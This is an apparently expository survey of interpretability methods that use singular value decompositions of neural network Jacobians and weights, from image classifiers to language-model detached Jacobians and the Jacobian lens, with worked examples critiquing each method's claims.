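One can't tell from the Jacobian at one image whether its patterns recur at others, so Wang and colleagues combine the maps of a whole dataset. They choose one output neuron, take its switched weight at each input, and stack these weights as the rows of a matrix. A classifier with ten classes gives ten matrices, each with its own SVD. The right singular vectors are still input patterns, but all inputs in the dataset now share them.

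In the example network, the switched weights for n₁ are (2, 1) at the input (2, 1) and (−3, −4) at the input (0.2, 0.2). Stacking them gives a matrix with singular values 5.40 and 0.93. The first pattern is (0.66, 0.76), with a coefficient of 2.07 at the first input and −4.99 at the second. So n₁ is sensitive to much the same combination of input components at both points, but with opposite signs.

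If a network were linear, every row would be identical and the matrix would have rank one. The more the maps vary, the more large singular values the matrix has. Wang and colleagues score this variation by dividing each of the top 10% of singular values by the largest one and summing the results. They then average the score over the ten classes.

On CIFAR-10, each matrix has 10,000 rows, one for each validation image, and 3,072 columns. The score therefore lies between 1 and about 307. They trained fully connected networks with about 12,000 hidden neurons, divided among one to four hidden layers:

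| Network | Score | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | 5.99 | 53.94% |
| 2 hidden layers | 13.94 | 54.23% |
| 3 hidden layers | 16.58 | 56.06% |
| 4 hidden layers | 21.40 | 56.34% |
| Ensemble of the last three | 8.75 | 57.60% |

The score and accuracy both rise with depth, but adding the second layer more than doubles the score while improving accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points. These networks date from 2016 and were weak even then, since a convolutional network in the same paper reached 92.1% accuracy.

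The ensemble, which combines the outputs of three networks, is an exception to the pattern. It has the highest accuracy in the table but a lower score than any of its members. Wang and colleagues argue that a measure of complexity should be lower for the ensemble, because averaging removes the parts of the functions on which the networks disagree. Their argument seems reasonable, but it means that a higher score doesn't generally indicate a better network.

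A second result supports the same conclusion. A training penalty designed to spread out the singular values of each layer's weights raised a three-layer network's score to 26.44, compared with 17.50 for dropout. Dropout still gave slightly better accuracy (57.88% against 57.28%).

Szymanski and colleagues' conceptual capacity also measures how much the maps vary, and it rose as networks performed worse on test images. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues mostly compared different designs and training methods on correct labels, while Szymanski and colleagues added random labels to the training data of a single design. Extra variety among the maps can help a network either fit real differences between images or memorise.

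*Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (Ye, 2025) looks at how the maps change during training. Ye trained a small bias-free network on MNIST, computed its linear map at each of 1,000 test images before and after training, and plotted the maps with t-SNE, which places similar items close together.

Before training, the maps for 4, 7 and 9 formed one mixed cluster. After training, they were mostly separate, and for most digits, maps of the same digit were closer together. The maps for 1 remained split into several groups, perhaps because people write it with or without a bar at the bottom.

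This suggests that images of the same digit come to have similar maps, which would make the patterns at one image more informative about others. But t-SNE can distort distances between groups, and Ye gives no numerical measure of how similar the maps are, which an SVD of the stacked maps would provide.

### Using the weights without an input

All these methods need inputs because the switches depend on them, but factorising the weight matrices doesn't need any. It gives one set of patterns for each layer, which stays fixed after training, and it usually takes little computation.

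For a convolutional layer, we first have to choose which matrix to factorise. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) flattens each filter into one row. The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so the matrix is 64 by 27. Its right singular vectors are small colour patches. We could instead write the layer's action on the whole image as a matrix, which for this layer would have about 3.2 million rows and 150,528 columns.

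The small matrix reflects that the layer does the same thing everywhere, but its singular values aren't the gains for a whole image, because neighbouring patches overlap. For example, a one-dimensional filter that adds two adjacent values, written as the row (1, 1), has a singular value of 1.41. But it doubles every value in a long constant signal, so its gain there is 2 (ignoring the ends), and it gives zero for a signal that alternates between 1 and −1.

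There are arguments for and against expecting the singular vectors of the weights to be meaningful. Praggastis and colleagues cite a finding that only activity aligned with the top singular vectors persists through ReLU. They also cite evidence that directions close to individual neurons are more meaningful than randomly rotated ones. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which favours networks that use neurons as separate units, and the SVD does not account for this.

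To find what a singular vector beyond the first layer responds to, Praggastis and colleagues draw on methods that search for an image that produces a strong response. Interpreting the decomposition requires images, although computing it does not.

Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, connect the layers instead. They square the dot product of each output direction of one layer with each input direction of the next. The result is 1 if the first direction feeds entirely into the second, and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions in a layer of 40 neurons, the average is 1/40, which gives a baseline for deciding which connections are significant.

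This was tried on a bias-free MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 40 neurons. After training, the directions with large singular values had strong connections to each other, while the rest looked random. Removing the rest changed test accuracy by at most about 1%. The part of the weights that the network needed could therefore be identified from the connections, without using any images.

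Meller and Berkouk's graph leaves out the activation function, which limits what it can explain. They point out that the graph would look the same if the activation function acted along a rotated set of axes instead of on individual neurons, even though the network would be different.

If we ignore the ReLUs in the example network and multiply its two weight matrices, we get a matrix with rows (−3, −4) and (−2, −5). This is the correct Jacobian at (0.2, 0.2), where all three hidden neurons are active. At (2, 1), the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (1, −2), so the product has both signs wrong for n₁.

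Weights are easier to interpret in transformers because most layers read from and write to a shared set of numbers. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) compare singular vectors directly with the model's vocabulary and find that many correspond to groups of related words. These groups contain words the model can produce rather than patterns in the text it receives.

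### Bilinear layers

One way to get exact patterns from weights alone is to change the network. A *bilinear layer* has no activation function. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

output = (wᵀx)(zᵀx)

Every such product is a quadratic function of the input, and so is any weighted sum of the layer's outputs. We can write it as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Q has an eigendecomposition with perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so

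xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(e₂ᵀx)² + …

The eigenvectors are patterns in the layer's input. The response to each pattern is its eigenvalue times the square of the input's projection onto it. Unlike a Jacobian, this decomposition is exact for every input.

The simplest case is a neuron that computes x₁x₂. Its patterns are "both inputs together", (0.71, 0.71), with an eigenvalue of 0.5, and "the difference", (0.71, −0.71), with an eigenvalue of −0.5. At the input (3, 2), the first pattern contributes 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.25 and the second contributes −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The total is 6, which equals 3 × 2.

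Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) develop this approach in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* and report that a few eigenvectors often account for most of an output's behaviour. The sign of each eigenvalue shows whether its pattern raises or lowers the output. But squaring gives a pattern and its negative the same effect, so a bright stripe on a dark background counts the same as a dark stripe on a bright one.

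The decomposition is also exact for only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, which a single symmetric matrix can't describe. The method also doesn't help with existing ReLU networks, which would need retraining with bilinear layers.

### A nonlinear singular value decomposition

A theory from May 2026 tries to extend SVD to the whole nonlinear function. Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, prove that most common architectures have a factorisation

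f(x) = UΣv(x)

As in ordinary SVD, U holds perpendicular output directions and Σ holds gains, but v is a nonlinear function instead of a matrix. It never maps two different inputs to the same point, and v(x) always has the same length as x.

The theorem requires that f(0) = 0 and that the ratio of output length to input length has an upper limit. Brown and colleagues meet the first condition by measuring inputs and outputs relative to a chosen reference input. They meet the second by restricting the inputs to a bounded region and, for transformers, limiting the length of the text.

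Their proof comes with a construction. For a network with m outputs, it works like this:

1. For each output, find the largest value of |fᵢ(x)| divided by the length of x.
2. Set the gain σᵢ slightly above √m times that value.
3. Define v(x) as the list of scaled outputs fᵢ(x)/σᵢ, followed by a copy of x, shrunk so that the whole list has the same length as x.

(Their formula for v looks more complicated but simplifies to this.) Multiplying the scaled outputs by their gains gives f(x), and the copy of x ensures that no two inputs have the same v(x).

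The construction works for nearly any function but explains very little about how the function works. Its output directions are just the individual output neurons, v contains the network's own outputs, and it doesn't produce a list of input patterns.

The construction doesn't reproduce ordinary SVD even when f is linear. For example, the 2×2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values of 6.71 and 2.24, but the construction gives gains of just over 9.06 and 4.24, one for each neuron. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it inflates the gains and doesn't recover a linear v from a linear function.

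The researchers also train networks with the factorisation built in. The last layer is a matrix K, everything before it forms a function g that preserves the input's length, and a second network learns to reverse g. The ordinary SVD of K gives the gains. The right singular vectors of K are directions in the output of g, and the second network turns points in that space back into images. They can hold the class scores fixed, vary everything else, and look at the resulting images.

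Distances in this space don't necessarily correspond to distances between inputs, as Brown and colleagues say they do. Preserving length fixes each point's distance from zero, but two inputs that are far apart can still end up close together. Brown and colleagues test only the distance from zero.

The most practical result comes from a privacy test on CIFAR-10, which measured how easily an attacker could tell whether a given image was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.635 against the paper's network and 0.696 against an ordinary convolutional network with the same gap between training and test accuracy. But the attack scored 0.736 against the paper's architecture when it was trained without the special objective, and changing which singular values of K were kept made no difference to the leakage. The benefit therefore seems to come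 from the training method rather than the decomposition.

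## Linear maps of language models and their singular vectors

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector of numbers for each token (its *embedding*) and passes these vectors through a stack of transformer layers. The layers produce an output embedding, and the model compares it with a vector for every token in its vocabulary to predict the next token.

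If a single matrix mapped a language model's input to its output, the matrix's singular vectors would pair input patterns with predictions. The Jacobian J(x) of a bias-free ReLU network is such a matrix, because J(x)x equals the network's output for input x. In a transformer, J(x)x is usually far from the output, even without biases.

### Why the ordinary Jacobian fails

The product J(x)x measures how fast the output changes as we scale up the whole input. Suppose that multiplying x by any positive α multiplies the output f(x) by αᵏ. Then J(x)x = k f(x) by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A bias-free ReLU network has k = 1, so J(x)x equals its output exactly. Transformers contain parts that do not scale this way.

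A normalisation layer divides a vector by its typical size, so the inputs (3, 4) and (6, 8) both give (0.85, 1.13). Scaling the input doesn't change the output, so k is 0 and the Jacobian times the input is zero, whatever the output is.

Gated layers multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. The simplest case is y = x₁x₂, which has k = 2. At (2, 1) its gradient is (1, 2), and the dot product of the gradient and the input is 4, twice the true output of 2.

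Attention moves information between tokens by taking a weighted average of vectors. The weights depend on the input through exponentials, so no single k describes attention.

We could fix these problems by adding the remainder as a bias, as with smooth activation functions, but an SVD of J would then decompose only part of the output, possibly a small part.

### Holding one factor constant

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, avoids the remainder by noticing that each of these parts is a product, in which one factor is linear in the input. The method runs the model normally, then tells the automatic differentiation software to treat the other factor as a constant. Programmers call this detaching. In the table, x* is the actual input and x is the variable that the derivative still follows:

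| Part | Ordinary computation | With one factor held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / √var(x) | x / √var(x*) |
| Swish activation | x · sigmoid(βx) | x · sigmoid(βx*) |
| SwiGLU gated layer | Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx | Swish(Wx*) ⊗ Zx |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) · W_V x | softmax(Q*K*ᵀ/√dₖ) · W_V x |

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying entry by entry. Q and K are the queries and keys, two linear functions of the input whose products determine how much each token's output depends on the other tokens. The number of entries in each key is dₖ. The frozen Swish is the "partly on" switch described earlier.

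With these factors frozen, every step is linear, so the whole model is too. Its derivative is the *detached Jacobian*, J⁺, which consists of one matrix for each input token:

y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ

Each matrix depends on the entire text but multiplies only its own token's embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. The equation holds only if the model's linear layers have no biases, as in many open-weight models.

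No part of Golden's method is entirely new. Mohan and colleagues froze the variance in the normalisation layers of their bias-free denoisers, and some propagation rules for feature attribution freeze the same terms as Golden does.

### Accuracy and computing time

In double precision, Golden reconstructed the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is about as good as the arithmetic allows. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output. The tests cover the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families up to Qwen 3 14B, with further demonstrations on DeepSeek, Phi, Mistral and OLMo models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), tested models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The error there was about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, so it shrinks with more precise arithmetic,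 as expected if the formula is exact.

For a text of eight tokens, the full set of matrices took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Golden reports 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in double precision on a 40-gigabyte card. (Fourteen billion weights at eight bytes each would fill 112 gigabytes, so that run must have kept the weights in a smaller format or partly outside the card.)

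For longer texts, Lanczos iteration can find the leading singular vectors without building the matrices, much like the power method for image networks. With Gemma 3 4B, this method produced the top 16 singular vectors for texts of up to 100 tokens. The longest text tested on an 80-gigabyte GPU was a little over 400 tokens, which is still short by current standards, and only the top singular vector was computed for each matrix.

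### Stable ranks

Golden computed the stable rank of each token's matrix for 100 short phrases. For the first token, the average was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.06 means that the other squared singular values sum to 6% of the largest. Later tokens had higher stable ranks in Qwen than in Llama.

The stable rank of 1.01 at the first position isn't typical of a word in the middle of a sentence. The first token had the largest singular values in every model shown, which the paper attributes to position becoming mixed up with meaning. Llama's text also starts with an artificial "beginning of text" marker, unlike Qwen's.

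In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer falls steadily with depth. The stable rank of each individual layer's map has a large peak near the end of the model.

The low stable rank doesn't quite justify the paper's conclusion that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation. Each term's contribution depends on σₖ(hₖᵀx), the singular value times the amount of the input that lies along its direction. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has a stable rank of 1.01, yet for the input (0, 5) the whole output comes from the second term. One could test the conclusion directly by keeping only the top few terms for each token and checking whether the model still predicts the same word.

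### Reading words from singular vectors

Golden turns the singular vectors into words. The left singular vectors are directions in the output space, so the model's own method of scoring vocabulary works on them. For each right singular vector, Golden finds the input embeddings that point in the most similar direction.

The main example is the phrase "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". The left singular vectors gave candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "first". The right singular vectors gave words from the phrase, such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear relation to it. The left and right vectors differ, unlike in a denoiser, because the model takes one word as input and predicts another.

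The same can be done for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which continues the phrase with "only", the early layers gave gibberish, and clear words had appeared by layer 25. Here are a few of the words at two depths:

| Singular vector | Layer 25 | Layer 33 |
|---|---|---|
| First | largest, most, first, bridge, gateway | only, first, last, bridge, main |
| Second | bridge, exit, eternity | planet, interior, coast, route, span |
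| Third | bridge, parliament, exit, symbolism | bridge, ship, orbit, Kuwait, Tulsa |

The first row is fairly convincing, since the predicted word rises to the top as the layers get closer to the output. The third is less convincing because the paper describes the place names as locations with notable bridges, and almost any city would seem to fit that description.

For Llama, the top two singular vectors look little like the final layer's until layer 11, and readable words appear even later. The paper says "only" emerges at layer 19, but it gives Llama's prediction as "most", so one of the two may be an error.

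Such lists can mislead, because a search for the nearest embedding always returns some word, however poor the match. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, and the words nearest to u are not the words nearest to −u. It is sensible to choose the sign that makes hₖᵀx positive, so that u is the direction in which this input pushes the output.

Golden also compared the two smaller models on the 100 phrases. In 21 of them, both models' top vectors contained common, grammatically likely next words. In 38, Qwen's lower-ranked vectors contained related words in other languages, although Golden writes that this happened in "nearly every example". For "The broken", they included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. These are one reader's judgements of word lists, but the Chinese words are unlikely to be a coincidence, because they name things that can break and the prompt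 contains no Chinese.

### What exact reconstruction proves

It follows from algebra that a great many linear maps give exactly the right output at a single input, so an error of 10⁻¹³ is not strong evidence that the detached Jacobian is *the* linear map of the model.

Take y = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 1) again. Freezing x₁ gives the map (0, 2), freezing x₂ gives (1, 0), and averaging the two gives (0.5, 1). All three return 2, which is correct. They disagree completely about which input matters:

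| Map at (2, 1) | Map times input | Predicted change if x₁ rises by 0.1 | Predicted change if x₂ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze x₁: (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Freeze x₂: (1, 0) | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average: (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Gradient: (1, 2) | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| True function | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The gradient gets the total wrong and both changes right. The frozen maps do the reverse, each missing at least one of the changes.

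The same choice arises in real models. In a SwiGLU layer, Golden freezes Swish(Wx) and lets the derivative pass through Zx. One could instead freeze Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish, and let the derivative pass through Wx. The reconstruction would be just as exact, but the singular vectors would generally differ.

A more extreme map needs no knowledge of the network at all. For any function f and any non-zero input x, the matrix

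M = f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖²

satisfies Mx = f(x), because xᵀx = ‖x‖². Its rank is one. In the example it is (0.8, 0.4), which again returns 2. So a matrix that says nothing about how the model works is both exact and of the lowest possible rank. It even composes from layer to layer: multiply one layer's M by the next layer's, and the product is the M of the two together. For a text with several tokens, we can join their embeddings into one long vector and do the same.

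The detached Jacobian is still more informative than M, because it comes from the model's actual weights, with a stated list of factors held fixed, and its right singular vectors don't have to resemble the input. But exactness and low rank are each weak evidence on their own, so the main evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as changing something and checking the result.

Golden writes that the map is "accurate only at the specific operating point" where the software computed it, and that the detached Jacobian is extremely different a short distance away. A ReLU network's map, by contrast, holds throughout a small region. The later version's title reflects this limitation by dropping the word "locally".

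The paper argues that this matters less for language models because they only ever receive the embeddings of real tokens, so nobody needs to explore the space in between. That is true but doesn't help much, because the changes we care about, such as swapping "bridge" for "road", are large jumps, and the frozen map can't reliably predict their effects. The swap would also change the attention weights, which the method takes as given. This is the old problem of explaining how the switches get set, and in a transformer the switches include the attention weights, which determine which words the model looks at.

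### The steering pilot

Golden did try one kind of intervention. The detached Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate" comes from a middle layer L, and multiplies the embeddings of a new phrase. The method blends the result into that layer's normal activity:

new activity = λ f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ) J_L⁺(x_steer) x_new

Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". When asked about a trip to New York, Gemma 3 12B made up a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Llama 3.1 8B put the bridge in the Grand Canyon.

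The paper presents this as validation that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. But it gives one example for each of three models and calls the results a pilot.

The test also doesn't show that J⁺ contributes more than the uninformative map M would. More examples wouldn't fix this without a comparison between the two. If M replaced J⁺ for the same steering phrase, multiplying the new phrase by M would give f_L(x_steer) times a single number, the overlap between the two phrases' embeddings. M would therefore add a multiple of the activity that "The Golden Gate" produces by itself. This is a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a layer's activity, and it may well produce bridges too if the overlap is positive. A matrix of nearly rank one does almost the same thing, because all its outputs lie close to one direction.

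### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* starts from a middle layer rather than the input and averages over many texts rather than describing one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Several groups have since analysed or rerun it.

The Jacobian lens is one of several tools for interpreting a middle layer's activity in terms of the model's own vocabulary. The oldest, the logit lens, scores that activity as if it came from the final layer. This works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, which represent information differently. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens computes its correction from the model's derivatives, without training.

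Write zₜ for the vector at token position t in the chosen layer, and yₛ for the final layer's vector at position s. The lens matrix is

J̄ = average of ∂yₛ/∂zₜ over texts, positions t, and positions s ≥ t

The readout multiplies zₜ by J̄, normalises the result, and converts it to vocabulary scores. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the highest-scoring tokens describe what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts, rather than what the model says in one particular context.

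The Jacobian lens uses ordinary derivatives, with no factors held constant. It is therefore not meant to reconstruct the output, and the non-uniqueness of frozen maps doesn't affect it. It does require choosing which texts to average over. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) follows the original method of using 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each 128 tokens long, and skips the first 16 positions.

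Every token in the vocabulary also has a direction in the middle layer, J̄ᵀw, where w is the vector the model uses to score that token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this direction is useful because, to first order, it raises the token's score most steeply on average across contexts. It need not be the steepest direction in any particular context.

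*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens also works mainly with single tokens, so ideas that take a whole phrase to express are harder to read.

### What the average measures

Multiplying a whole activity vector by a matrix of derivatives is odd, because derivatives describe small changes. Yan and colleagues offer a justification. If the middle layer's activities follow a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative equals the slope of the least-squares line through the data. The lens is then close to the best linear prediction of the final layer's contents.

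We can check this with f(z) = z³. When z is a standard Gaussian, the average derivative is 3, and so is the least-squares slope. But when z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 and the slope is 0.6. (The best line generally needs a constant as well, which the lens leaves out.)

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian argument because transformer activations are non-Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this and derive a formula for the resulting bias. In measurements on Qwen3-8B, the error shrank as the chosen layer got closer to the output, which fits with the lens failing in early layers. So the Gaussian argument may be a tolerable approximation in late layers but a poor one in early layers, where a lens is most needed.

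Yan and colleagues also found that position pairs contribute unevenly to the average, with a small share supplying most of the squared size of the derivatives. Some of these pairs link a token to itself or its close neighbours, and others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, much of the text. Using only the top 10% to 20% of positions improved the lens's readouts of intermediate concepts. They tried to separate the two kinds of influence but couldn't, because the readouts of both got better or worse together.

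### The spectrum of an averaged Jacobian

Averaging Jacobians can change their singular values drastically. Suppose the Jacobian for one text has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the Jacobian for another has rows (1, 0) and (0, 10). Each has a stable rank of 1.01. Their average has rows (5.5, 0) and (0, 5.5), so it has a stable rank of 2 and no preferred direction.

Ostrow and colleagues prove a larger version of this and look for it in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer one token ahead, on texts ranging from poems to contracts to Python code. When they plotted the top 100 singular values of each matrix in two dimensions, the mean Jacobian didn't look like the individual ones, so we can't apply conclusions from the spectrum of one text's map to the lens, or vice versa.

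So what does a large singular value of J̄ mean? Their answer splits it into three factors. For an input direction v of length one:

- a is the average length of the response to v.
- ρ_τ is the share of that length that survives averaging over later token positions.
- ρ_c is the share of what remains that survives averaging over contexts.

The length of J̄v is a × ρ_τ × ρ_c, so the largest singular value is the largest value this product can take. Each later singular vector maximises the same product among the directions at right angles to all earlier ones.

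For example, suppose direction A always produces the same response, with a length of 1.5. Direction B always produces a response of length 2, but the response points one way in half the contexts and at right angles to that in the other half. The average of B's responses has a length of only 1.41, so A ranks higher even though B has the stronger effect in every context.

The split is true by definition, since the numerators and denominators cancel. It is useful because it shows that the lens is biased towards effects that are strong, stay steady along the text, and work the same way everywhere. A document's topic would qualify, but word type would not, because it changes from one word to the next. According to Ostrow and colleagues, this bias explains why, when researchers asked Claude to concentrate on one thing while solving another, the lens picked up the first.

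Combinations of a few token directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the original study's activities. These directions can still matter, because the singular values of J̄ measure effects on the output, and a direction can have a large, consistent effect even when the activity hardly varies along it. PCA of the recorded activities would rank such a direction near the bottom.

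The theory omits each position's effect on itself because its formula starts one token ahead. Others include it when they define the lens. Yan and colleagues found that this effect is especially prominent in later layers, so the theory may describe those layers less well.

### Checking the theory on small transformers

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a problem with a known answer. They generated sequences from three hidden variables, each moving around its own ring of states, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol. They changed how the variables behaved so that they could predict the order in which the lens should recover them.

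When the variables kept their state with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the singular vectors lined up with them in order of persistence in every training run, as predicted. When the variables moved around the ring at different speeds, the stationary one was predicted to come first and the fastest last. This happened in every run for the lens at the first layer, and in all but one run for the lens at the second.

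The third test made some variables depend on context by sometimes flipping the observed state. The order was again as predicted, but the results were noisier. For the variable that should have had no consistent effect, the transformers showed much more consistency than the theory predicts. Some singular vectors also matched other things, such as whether the state was visible at that moment.

This is better evidence than a list of plausible words, because the researchers fixed the correct patterns in advance. It resembles the disk images for denoisers and has the same weakness, since the networks are tiny and the hidden variables are independent by design. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they study only toy models.

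They also propose a variant that weights later positions by a wave instead of equally. A slow wave emphasises steady information, and a fast one information that changes from token to token. In the toy task, the variant picked out variables that changed at the wave's speed. Whether it would find syntax in a real language model is unknown.

### Causal tests

The original study's main claim is causal. As Wang and Reid summarise it, a band of middle layers holds representations that the model can put into words, depends on for its behaviour, and uses for flexible rather than automatic tasks. Gurnee and colleagues compare this band to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain.

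In the tests, researchers edit the activity z using a token's direction and then observe the model's output. If d is that direction scaled to length one, they can add it (z + αd), remove it (z − (zᵀd)d), or swap it for another token's direction.

Wang and Reid repeated these experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, and on two looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. They report that the edits changed the models' words and answers in the predicted, concept-specific ways, a kind of evidence that is mostly missing for the detached Jacobian.

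The most instructive example uses the riddle "the currency used in the country shaped like a boot", which never mentions the word "Italy". In Qwen, the averaged Jacobian across 39 layers was nearly useless by general measures, and its top token matched the model's output only 2% of the time, but "Italy" was still recoverable. Most directions cancel out over that distance because they vary from text to text, while a few meaningful ones remain.

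The lens and the edits worked less well in the looped models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and the lens lost "Italy" between one loop and the next, although it was present in both. Edits had to continue through every remaining loop because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. In Huginn-0125, edits worked only within about two repetitions. When the researchers changed something the model had computed itself, the change appeared in its output 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts, a concept they had inserted never appeared in its reports.

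Some findings also depended on the details of the method. In one test, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did. Two other results, based on only the top eight tokens, did not hold under a more thorough measure.

These interventions support the token directions, which aren't singular vectors. The two are related, since each token direction is a mixture of the right singular vectors of J̄:

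J̄ᵀw = σ₁(u₁ᵀw)h₁ + σ₂(u₂ᵀw)h₂ + …

If J̄ had rank one, every token direction would lie along h₁, and adding "Italy" could differ from adding "France" only in strength or sign. Concept-specific edits therefore require several usable singular vectors. But the edits don't show that any one of those vectors is meaningful alone. Testing that would require moving a model's activity along h₁ or h₂ and comparing the effect with that of a step of the same length in a random direction.

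## Whether the patterns are independent, and what other factorisations find

Szymanski and colleagues say that SPA, their approach to blind source separation, separates a layer's activity into "independent patterns". Their definition guarantees only that the patterns are orthogonal, and the features a layer detects need not be.

### Orthogonal directions and independent amounts

Suppose a layer detects two patterns, (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and has one neuron for each, so that these are the two columns of V. The patterns are 45 degrees apart. SVD has to return perpendicular directions, so it can't return both. In fact it returns neither:

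| Singular pattern | Singular value |
|---|---|
| (0.924, 0.383) | 1.307 |
| (−0.383, 0.924) | 0.541 |

The first singular pattern lies exactly halfway between the true ones, and the second is the direction perpendicular to it. The singular patterns also depend on how active the neurons are. If the second neuron's activity doubles, its column becomes (1.414, 1.414) and the first singular pattern moves to (0.788, 0.615), although the layer still detects the same two patterns.

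Statistical independence is a different property. It concerns the amounts of the patterns across many inputs, and it holds if knowing the amount of one pattern tells us nothing about the amount of the other. To see the difference, build each input as p × (1, 0) + q × (0.707, 0.707), where two separate coin flips set p and q to 1 or −1. PCA on these inputs gives the same two directions as before. The amounts of each are:

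| p | q | Amount of (0.924, 0.383) | Amount of (−0.383, 0.924) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.85 | 0 |

The amounts in the last two columns are uncorrelated, since each averages zero and their product is always zero. But they are far from independent, because when one is non-zero the other must be zero. The true amounts p and q are independent, even though their directions aren't perpendicular.

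SPA analyses a single input, so the amounts of its patterns have no distribution across inputs in which they could be independent. The nearest equivalent is to compare how the neurons mix the patterns. SVD makes the mixing coefficients of any two patterns orthogonal across the layer's neurons, but SPA doesn't subtract the mean first, so the coefficients can still be correlated and therefore not independent.

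"Independent" could also mean linearly independent, which only requires that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Singular patterns are linearly independent, but so are (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and so are almost any two directions picked at random.

### Every factorisation needs an assumption

If P holds the true patterns in its columns and M holds the amounts in which the neurons mix them, then V = PM. For any invertible matrix R, we can also write

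V = (PR)(R⁻¹M)

which is just as exact but has different patterns. The matrix V alone can't tell us which version is right. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, make this point about recordings of brain activity: blind source separation needs assumptions, and different assumptions generally give different sources.

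Szymanski and colleagues write that in SPA "there is no interpretation, just descrambling". They contrast it with relevance-propagation rules that build in a view of what a good explanation looks like, which they say risks confirmation bias. That worry is reasonable, and nobody chose right angles to make SPA's heatmaps look plausible. But requiring the patterns to be at right angles is still an assumption about the sources. They don't test SPA on data with known sources, which would show how often the assumption holds.

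Even when the true patterns are perpendicular, SVD may not find them. Take these two contribution matrices, written row by row:

| Matrix | Singular values | Singular patterns |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 0), (0, 0.99) | 1.01, 0.99 | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| (1, 0.01), (0.01, 1) | 1.01, 0.99 | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) |

The patterns rotate by 45 degrees even though no entry differs by more than 0.01. When two singular values are exactly equal, as in the example network's Jacobian at (2, 1), the choice of their two patterns is arbitrary. When two singular values are close, it is safer to interpret the plane that the two patterns span than either pattern separately.

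The arbitrary sign also causes trouble when we compare images. SVD might return a pattern for one image and its negative for the next, so averaging the two would cancel a pattern present in both. We can ignore the sign when measuring similarity, or flip the patterns to match before averaging.

SVD can also return fewer patterns than the layer detects. With two inputs there are at most two singular patterns, but a layer might detect three, say (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). If it has one neuron for each, SVD returns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with singular values of 1.41 and 1. The first matches the middle pattern only because the example is symmetric, and the second matches none of the three.

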